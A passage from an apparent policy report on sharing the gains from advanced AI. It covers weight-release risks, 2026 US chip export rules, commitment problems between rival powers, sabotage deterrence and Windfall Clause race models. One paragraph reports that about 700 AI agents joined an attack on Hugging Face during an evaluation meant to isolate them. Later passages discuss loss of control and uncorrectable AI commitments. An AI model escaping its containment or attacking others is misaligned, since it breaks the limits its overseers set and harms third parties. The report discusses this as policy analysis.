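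This danger grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with the weights of a powerful model, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. The earlier argument for spreading wealth among several owners used the same reasoning, since one generous owner could be enough to meet everyone's basic needs. But one reckless owner of dangerous capabilities could be enough to harm everyone, so it makes sense to spread money widely and be much more careful with weights.

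GovAI recommends giving people controlled access through an API, at least at first, instead of releasing the model. The developer can then limit how far customers modify it and enforce rules against harmful use. GovAI also suggests regular audits and reporting requirements for shared resources. These measures would let a giver cut off one abuser while everyone else keeps access, which is impossible once other people have copies of the weights.

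Withholding technology may only delay its spread. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given quality falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate continued, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $1 million four years later. A delay can still be useful, especially if defenders use the time to prepare.

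All of this assumes that people still control the AI systems that produce the gains, which is not guaranteed. A treaty that divides the gains between two governments is worthless to both if neither can direct those systems. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during an evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. The incident did not change who controls the world's wealth, but it shows that a developer can misjudge what its own systems will do.

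Suppose that a general loss of control would leave both powers with 1 unit. The limits in the table above then apply only if a deal leaves the risk of losing control unchanged. For a leader with a 90% chance of winning, a deal that cut that risk from 20% to 10% would raise the acceptable risk of being overrun from 2.7% to about 13%. A deal that raised the risk of losing control from 10% to 20% would not be worth signing even if the rival were certain to keep the peace.

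GovAI thinks sharing might slow a dangerous race by making it less bad to lose. But shared chips and training methods could bring more developers to the frontier, and some researchers fear that stronger competition would lead companies to cut back on safety testing. Payments that continue no matter who is ahead would make losing less bad without adding competitors, provided that recipients don't spend them on a competing AI programme.

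### Whether markets would spread the gains anyway

Governments don't need to take these risks if ordinary trade will bring AI's benefits to everyone. Most people can benefit from AI systems without building them, as they do with cars. GovAI notes that by early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using leading models was falling quickly.

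However, a low price in a rich country can still be high in a poor one. GovAI calculates that moderate use of a leading model through an API then cost about $18 a month. This was some 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Prices for a given level of ability may well keep falling, but people will still need internet connections and electricity to use the models.

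The market argument is more convincing for access to AI than for money. Competition may well bring a farmer in Ethiopia a cheap and excellent AI adviser, but it won't give her a share of the developer's profits or replace her income if machines elsewhere make her crops unprofitable. The more serious doubt about such payments is whether anyone will make them. Only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations' foreign-aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, and both governments and companies may prefer to spend on staying ahead of rivals.

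Sharing could also slow the creation of new benefits. Leading developers use scarce chips and staff to make advances that might later spread to everyone, so moving those resources elsewhere could leave even the recipients worse off. Others reply that slower progress would give governments and researchers more time to make AI safe. This dispute is about development resources and hardly applies to the other two groups. GovAI therefore proposes starting with digital infrastructure and with applications for health, farming and public services, which are useful now and do little to help anyone build dangerous systems.

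### Dependence on the giver

Recipients have reasons to be cautious too. GovAI describes two ways a leading state could use sharing to coerce them. It could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions. Or it could provide access on good terms, wait until schools and hospitals relied on it, then threaten to withdraw it. Even safety rules made in good faith can entrench an unequal relationship. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states accepted restrictions that the nuclear powers did not, and this difference has become more contentious over time.

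Experience in other fields gives some support to these fears. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research but usually fail to get a share of the resulting products, including those used in pandemics. These countries have also struggled to use space technology to develop their economies, despite the United Nations' call for space exploration to benefit all humankind. Both examples suggest that a general commitment to share does little for people who have no way to insist on it.

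A country that refused help might still buy its AI from American or Chinese companies and face the same threat of being cut off. A recipient can protect itself better by using several suppliers and by asking for help that nobody can take back, such as training for engineers or the weights of models too weak to be dangerous. Wiaterek and Snoeij think countries with large markets could demand better terms, and suggest India as a possible leader because AI companies want its customers.

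An international body could also reduce dependence on any single government. Ho and colleagues describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced AI or buy access to it for societies that lack it. One precedent they cite is the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, which holds reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. They acknowledge that the Collaborative might struggle to distribute powerful systems widely, because people could also use them for harm. It would also achieve little where people lacked the training and infrastructure to use them.

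### Export controls and export promotion in the United States

In late 2026, the United States tightened limits on rivals and campaigned to sell to nearly everyone else. Official documents from this period often call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

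In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips combined. The rule exempts computing that companies use only to recommend products or content to customers, so it makes some attempt to separate commercial benefits from strategic ones.

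The rule also applies to some chips that are already abroad. A data centre that later starts using them to provide restricted access needs new US authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Physical chips are therefore legally easier to revoke than the earlier table suggests, although a government still has to find out how their owners are using them.

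The change is a warning to countries that worry about dependence. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain American-linked buyers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided as a service. BIS now also maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal under a 2023 rule. A company that relied on the earlier advice to build a data centre could reasonably feel that the terms had changed after it spent the money.

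The policy is less consistent about what the United States cannot take back. The new rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which officials had already said they would not enforce. Holland & Knight notes that this also removed the older rule's export control on model weights. The government tightened its control of rented computing power, which it can cut off, but dropped a specific control on weights, which it can't recall. Companies still have commercial reasons to guard their best models, but these may not always match the country's security interests.

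Officials have also disagreed about how strict to be with China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster. If they are right, BIS was rushing these sales while it was closing another route to advanced computing power.

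The American SI Exports Program is the promotional side of the policy. In November 2026 the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Their packages combine hardware, data tools, AI models, cyber security and applications. Officials will help market these packages abroad, but selection does not come with a contract. Selected companies could also get faster export licences and access to federal finance, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* reported shortly before the announcement. The program partly aims to persuade foreign buyers to choose American technology over Chinese.

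The programme could spread AI's benefits, but buyers pay for what they receive, and the packages leave control of the technology largely with the United States and its companies. It could also be redundant. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the government to use the programme for economic statecraft, not merely to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A subsidy would help a country that could not otherwise afford a package, but a rich customer would probably buy one without help. After November's changes, a foreign government may care more about how long an approval will last than about how quickly Washington grants it.

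## What would make a promise to share hold

A power that promises to share the gains from AI will have to keep its promise later, when nobody else may be strong enough to enforce it. A rival that expects to be unable to enforce the promise may refuse a deal that would have left both better off. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it. Companies and citizens can often sue over a broken agreement, but no court can force a great power to honor one.

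### Why a rising power's promise fails

Fearon used this problem to explain preventive wars, which a state starts because it expects to grow weaker. His model runs over many periods, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.2 tomorrow. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, and fighting costs each side 0.1 per period. The declining state can expect the following.

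| | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight today | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Keep the peace, at best | 1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 1.1 |

Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize today, it will have the stronger bargaining position tomorrow. A war would then be worth only 0.1 to the declining state, so the rising state can offer 0.1 and expect the declining state to accept. The declining state therefore attacks today.

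If they fight today, the declining state can expect 1.4 and the rising state 0.2, so war wastes 0.4 of a possible 2. Both would do better if the declining state took the whole prize today and 0.6 tomorrow, for totals of 1.6 and 0.4. But the rising state would not accept 0.4 tomorrow, because by then it could expect 0.7 from a war. Even if it gave up everything above 0.7, the declining state would get 1.3 in all, less than the 1.4 it expects from fighting today.

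This can happen even when neither state is aggressive and both agree about the odds and understand each other's aims. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He argues that this made Berlin more willing to risk war, but doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

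Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition behind such cases. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. In the example, the amount the rising state can secure by fighting grows by 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7, which exceeds the surplus of 0.4.

Powell also considered a case where the states care almost as much about the future as about the present and war destroys a fraction d of the prize. The declining state fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d / (1 − d). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 25 points if it would destroy a fifth. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough.

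### A state about to be overtaken in AI

A sudden lead in AI could shift power much faster than Russia's growth did. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50% chance that the first country to build superintelligence alone would then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Such a country could ignore any treaty it had signed. Its rival might not object to the technology itself. If the leader could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, the rival would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. Without a guarantee, the rival must either act early or depend on the leader's goodwill.

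*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. The usual case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a rival also has strong reasons to attack before the leader finishes.

The leader could try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and identifies two obstacles. First, a penalty that would deter a country today may no longer deter it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. If the winner in Forethought's model broke a promise to split the total evenly, a penalty equal to everything it owned when it signed would cancel only 0.2% of its gain. Second, intentions change. A later president may not share the views of the one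 who signed, and overwhelming power may change the views of anyone who holds it.

States normally show good faith by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would not make. Patell and Guest explain that this works badly here because an aggressive state that expects to dominate has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful state does, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifice and wait. Public promises are slightly better, because a state that breaks them loses its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might no longer need a good reputation abroad.

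These arguments don't make war likely. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what they were fighting over. No shift in power would then justify starting one under Powell's formula. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack over it. But Powell's formula counts only the share of the prize each side can expect. A government that thought its country's survival was at stake might accept a risk of nuclear war, and might also hope that a strike on a few data centres would not lead to one.

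Doubt about the future makes peace easier. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. The leader then needs to reduce the rival's fear but doesn't have to remove it. In the two-period example, if there is an even chance that power will shift, the declining state gets 0.1 tomorrow if it does and can still get at least 0.7 if it doesn't. If the rising state concedes everything today, peace is therefore worth at least 1 + (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 1.4 to the declining state, which is as much as fighting is worth.

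### Growing together under the threat of retaliation

Forethought suggests that two powers could expand in step and keep roughly the balance they started with. If one grew too fast or tried to seize extra resources, the other would retaliate. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Cold War treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals worked in a similar way, with satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so each side stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from breaking the agreement.

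A promise to share is hard to sustain if a breach could be decisive. Suppose two powers each receive 5 units a year while both keep the agreement. A power that cheats gets 9 units for one year, after which retaliation leaves it with 2 a year. If the powers value every unit equally, neither will cheat as long as it values next year's units at more than about 57% of this year's. But suppose cheating also has some chance of bringing total victory and 10 units every year afterwards. If that chance is above 37.5%, a power gains more by cheating, however much it cares about the future.

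Fearon compares rivals in this position to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't deter this, because the victim would be dead. An AI race would be similar if one side could build a decisive lead in secret, and Forethought thinks the technologies for doing so might be fairly easy to hide.

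A rising state can also reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon suggests that the European practice of "compensation" worked this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let the others make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. The equivalent in AI would be power-sharing, which would carry all the risks of handing over chips or model weights. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that adds to their military strength. They never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, but a sudden large shift in those odds can start one. This suggests that transferring computing power in stages would be safer than releasing a powerful model all at once.

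A fixed-term agreement could be enough for a rival that expects the leader's advantage to be temporary, which Patell and Guest think possible. But if one side overtakes the other before the term ends, the review will resemble the second period of the example.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can already stop each other from pulling far ahead, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. A country that expected such attacks would have less reason to race for superintelligence on its own.

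Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the debate and breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. The figure is rough because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate.

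Critics doubt that China would risk a strike on American soil, which could lead to nuclear war. China might prefer to catch up by copying or stealing American models. It would also have trouble deciding when to act because, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event, a developer's computing power can grow in steps that are each too small to justify a response. The United States could then move its projects underground or spread them over many sites.

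Supporters reply that a threat can work without a clear line. Russia doesn't know exactly which drone or jet a NATO country would shoot down, and this uncertainty makes it more careful. China could also begin with cyberattacks, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate. Protecting data centres would take years, and China might have caught up by then.

The threat of sabotage would help a sharing agreement mainly by keeping the odds close to even, since the gain from a deal is largest when neither side is a clear favourite. But the threat does not itself give anyone a share, and it works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Delaney observes that someone who favoured this strategy might oppose the strictest cyber security, because rivals need to be able to see and disrupt each other's work. The same security weaknesses could let criminals steal a dangerous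 model. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### AI systems that bind their owners

A government might be able to build machines that would enforce an agreement even if the government later changed its mind. Forethought imagines AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer benefited anyone. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system served a similar purpose for nuclear retaliation, but an AI system could respond proportionately to small breaches. Each power could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement.

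Another approach is to build AI that refuses to help its owner attack. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to a *model specification*, the document where a developer sets out how its AI should behave. If every powerful American system reliably refused to help overthrow a foreign government, the United States could not use those systems to do it.

This safeguard needs several things that nobody can yet provide. Developers can't make their models refuse reliably, because users keep finding ways around the rules. A foreign inspector would have to confirm that the known systems had the safeguard and that no secret system lacked it. Inspections would also have to be repeated, because anyone with a model's weights can remove some safeguards cheaply. Even with the safeguard in place, the owner could use an AI system for ordinary research and then turn the resulting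 inventions into weapons without its help. Each generation of AI may also help to build the next, so the safeguard would have to pass to every successor.

This kind of commitment would create a danger if it worked, because it depends on engineers being unable to correct an AI system, which they would want to do if it had the wrong goals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* also warns that AI systems that could commit themselves more firmly than people would find it easier both to reach agreements and to make credible threats. A device that could enforce an even split of the gains could also enforce one party's demand for nine-tenths of them.

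A more modest version would restrict particular weapons. In 1987 Drexler described "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest compare them with the locks that prevent people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation. A rival might trust even an imperfect shield, as long as a surprise attack with it would probably fail. But engineers would have to define "attack" using signals that a machine can recognise and the owner cannot fake.

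### Assets in escrow

With *escrow*, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner keeps a promise. This creates a material penalty that doesn't depend on voters or on other countries' opinions. Patell and Guest see three difficulties.

If a third party holds assets as security for a promise and returns them on a fixed date, the owner can break the promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead of money. The United States could house many of its chips in a country over which it has little influence and use them remotely for as long as it likes. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

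The amount is also hard to set, because any sum a legislature would approve today may look trivial after an AI boom. Chips help here too if the agreement specifies a share of all computing power instead of a fixed number of chips, since the penalty would then grow with the owner's wealth. But a country strong enough to overpower its rival might still take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the aggressor would have to strike the rival and the host at once. That would make an attack harder, but a power with a decisive advantage might manage it, or might quickly replace the chips.

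Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. They would first combine weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy and a stronger role for Congress in approving the use of force, and save escrow for when the risk of preventive war seemed serious.

### An enforcer that both sides build

Forethought describes a military force that two powers could instead build together, run by AI systems and strong enough to punish either side for breaking the agreement. Governments have never managed to build a world police force, partly because whoever captured it would control everyone. Forethought hopes that AI systems designed by both sides could be tamper-proof and easy to inspect.

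The enforcer would have to stay stronger than either country as both grew, so both would have to keep supplying it with their best technology. They would also have to agree on who could repair or update it, and a flaw in its goals would leave both unable to protect themselves from it. It would resemble the lone superpower that the agreement was meant to prevent, except that neither country would own it.

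Forethought also considers a gradual merger in which the powers combine functions they would otherwise duplicate. European states did this with trade, competition policy and, in many cases, currency, partly to make war between them less likely. Countries that rely on each other lose more by breaking an agreement. But the merger has to be well under way before one side pulls ahead, and European integration took decades.

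### Earlier promises to share a technology

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Members able to help are also supposed to contribute to peaceful uses elsewhere, with due regard for the needs of developing countries.

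Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no amounts or deadlines for sharing nuclear technology. Inspectors check whether recipients misuse nuclear material, but nobody measures whether suppliers share enough. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed a group to tighten controls on what they sold. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but in 1978 Congress required countries receiving such exports to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India, which had never joined the treaty, refused, and France took over the supply in 1982. The treaty has had considerable success in limiting the spread of weapons, but its record on sharing suggests that a vague duty to share can survive for decades without guaranteeing anyone a particular benefit.

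Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite communications network, had much more precise terms. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat owned about 61% of it and could block any important decision. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's ownership share was based on its use of the system. Votes on the board were based on ownership, but no member could cast more than 40% of them. Members received a return on the capital they invested, and all users paid the same rate for the same type of service.

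The arrangement lasted until 2001, when Intelsat, which by then had well over 100 member countries, became a private company. The American share had fallen to about a fifth, so the United States had given up majority control and still kept to the agreement. But it had needed partners, because an international telephone call requires someone to receive it, and every new member made the network more valuable, whereas a country with a powerful AI system can use it at home without anyone's cooperation. The Soviet Union also stayed out and set up a rival network, so Intelsat never had to keep two hostile powers in the same agreement.

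The rules for mining the deep seabed are the closest precedent for dividing future wealth. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the minerals there "the common heritage of mankind". A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value and leave one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, an international mining company. If the Enterprise couldn't buy the technology it needed on the open market, miners had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms. Member states also had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

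The United States refused to sign the convention, and most other industrial countries did not ratify it. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that removed the compulsory sale of technology, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the limits on production, but kept the reserved sites. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not. By 2025 nobody had begun commercial mining under the convention, so there was no mining revenue to share. In April of that year President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine in international waters without approval under the convention.

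Governments had made this deal early, as Forethought recommends, before anyone knew how much the minerals were worth. The terms still didn't last long enough to produce any income, because the countries with the technology could stay out and the others wanted them to join. Fixed shares in an AI treaty would be just as fragile if the leading developers could do well without the treaty.

### Joint AI projects and treaties

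If rivals developed the most advanced AI together, neither would pull ahead, so there would be no rising power to fear. Forethought cites a similar 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a stricter version in which a single international facility would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, and cloud companies would enforce the ban.

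Members of MAGIC would share the benefits of its work. It would first work on specific scientific problems, such as finding medical treatments, and give the results to all members. Sharing these results with each additional country would cost little or nothing. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would divide the economic gains "equitably".

The proposal contains no formula for that division, so the dispute over shares would remain. Countries that didn't sign would have no claim, although they would bear some of the risk. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that broad participation conflicts with security. They suggest many countries could take part in the ban while few took part in the most sensitive research. The countries outside the laboratory would then have to trust those inside, which is the original commitment problem on a smaller scale. A member could also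 leave with what its scientists had learned and continue the work at home. Better algorithms would make this easier by reducing the computing power a secret project needs. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the legal limit on computing power over time.

Other proposals would stop development before dividing the gains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications. The treaty would protect benefits people already have, but it would forbid the systems that produce most of the wealth in Forethought's model. If the halt ended without an agreement on how to divide the gains, the race could start again, and whoever had prepared best would have an advantage.

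States might still join such a halt out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium and finds that a moratorium can serve a state's interests, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is. In the paper's assessment, opportunities for a moratorium are currently limited, though there are some signs of change.

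### Official talks in late 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on advanced AI, but not on how to divide the gains. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. That month, the United States tightened its limits on China's remote access to chips. As announced, the arrangement commits neither side to share anything. An incident channel could still give officials practice exchanging sensitive information, which most of the enforcement schemes above would require.

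The United Nations is discussing a weaker form of sharing. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its topics include helping poorer countries gain the skills and computing power to use AI. Secretary-General António Guterres has separately proposed a voluntary fund of up to $3 billion to support this. Neither effort includes a claim on AI profits. The Dialogue also excludes military uses, so it can't address the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, and it has no power to bind anyone. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

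## Company pledges to share profits, and their effect on a race

The Windfall Clause is an AI company's binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. The money could help people who would otherwise gain little from AI, but the promise relies on courts that can enforce it. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2020 report developed it into a detailed proposal. Some researchers also think the promise itself could make a race between AI companies safer.

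### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits against world output, so that general economic growth doesn't turn an ordinary profit into a windfall. They count an annual profit of at least 1% of world output as a windfall. Their example schedule for sharing profits works like income-tax brackets.

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice given away |
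|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. In the report's other example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe $24.12 billion on the second slice and $464 billion on the third, for a total of $488.12 billion.

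When the report came out, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% bracket so that a company would get used to paying while the sums were small. Early payments would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

The schedule applies to each company separately, so the total owed depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. One company with profits of 4.5% of world output would owe about 0.7% of world output. Five companies with profits of 0.9% each would earn the same amount in total but together owe only 0.04%. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that rivals may copy, steal or independently rediscover AI capabilities, which could prevent any one company from taking the whole market. AI could then make shareholders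 very rich without triggering large payments. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their clause suits only the windfall scenario, and they want other policies to cover other scenarios.

### Whether directors may sign, and why they might want to

Directors have a legal duty to act in their company's interests. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts allow corporate gifts if they are reasonable and could benefit the company. Half of a company's top slice of profit would be an extraordinary gift. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day the company signs it, and they compare it with stock options. Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier in 2005, gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options that year, which he later exercised for more than $5.3 billion. The award looks excessive in hindsight, but it was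 probably reasonable when Facebook made it.

To estimate the expected cost, they suppose that a company has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. With a 10% discount rate, they put the present cost at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They get this figure by multiplying each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for every year, gives about $1.1 billion.

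The cost of a pledge rises steeply as a windfall becomes more likely. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same payments starting in ten years, the pledge would cost it about $207 billion today. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider the project urgent, for much the same reason that Forethought wants states to make early deals.

A company that pledges to share its profits could hope for loyal customers, easier recruitment and less hostility from governments. The report cites a study that found that wages were 38% lower at companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility. AI researchers with several job offers seem unlikely to accept such a large pay cut for a promise that may never cost their employer anything.

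The political motive is more convincing. If a company made extreme profits during mass unemployment, governments might tax or seize its wealth anyway, so it might give up little by promising to share it first. Union Minière, a Belgian company that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, faced criticism and calls for nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

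### Why rivals in a race cut safety

The case for a safer race begins with a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Each company has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster. Safety takes time, so a company's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A higher μ makes differences in capability matter more relative to the time that safety takes.

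If there is a disaster, every company gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where the *enmity* e measures how much a company dislikes losing to a rival. At e = 0 a company doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.3, its rival has 1.0, and enmity is 0.5. Each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, it scores 0.6, and the rival can win by setting its own safety just below 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while losing is worth only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the rival does it. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.6. The rival would now have to go below 0.3 to win, which would be worth less than the 0.3 it gets by losing, so it no longer gains by undercutting the leader. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

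In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Companies that are nearly level therefore take enormous risks. *Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams, greater enmity and, more surprisingly, information about the other teams can each increase the danger.

### How a pledge changes the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Every company dislikes the donations to some degree, e_wc, on the same scale as enmity. At 0, a company values a donation as much as its own profit, and at 1 it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. The pledge has the same effect on safety as lowering the enmity to

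e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × e_wc)

Suppose the two companies above pledge half of the prize (τ = 0.5) and mildly dislike the donations (e_wc = 0.3). Winning is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. The effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.29. With its advantage of 0.3, the leader can now be completely safe and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.85, and its rival's from 0.3 to 0.6.

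Most companies would have to sign without knowing how large anyone's lead will be. If μ = 2 and each company's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the expected safety of a two-company race is

μ / 3e − (μ − e)³ / 3eμ²

With e = 0.5, this gives an expected safety of 1.333 − 0.5625 = 0.77. If there is no disaster, a company that is equally likely to win or lose gets an average prize of 0.75, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.77 = 0.58. The pledge raises expected safety to 0.86. It also lowers the average prize slightly, to 0.725, but each company's expected payoff rises to 0.62.

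Both companies gain because the extra safety is worth more to them than the money they expect to give away. The public also gains, because the risk of disaster falls from 23% to 14% and good causes receive half of the prize if all goes well. The pledge is therefore an ex ante Pareto improvement over a race without one.

The size of the pledge matters a great deal. The table uses the same race and the same mild dislike of the donations.

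| Share of the prize pledged | Expected safety | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 79% | 0.59 |
| 18% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 86% | 0.62 |
| All | 100% | 0.70 |

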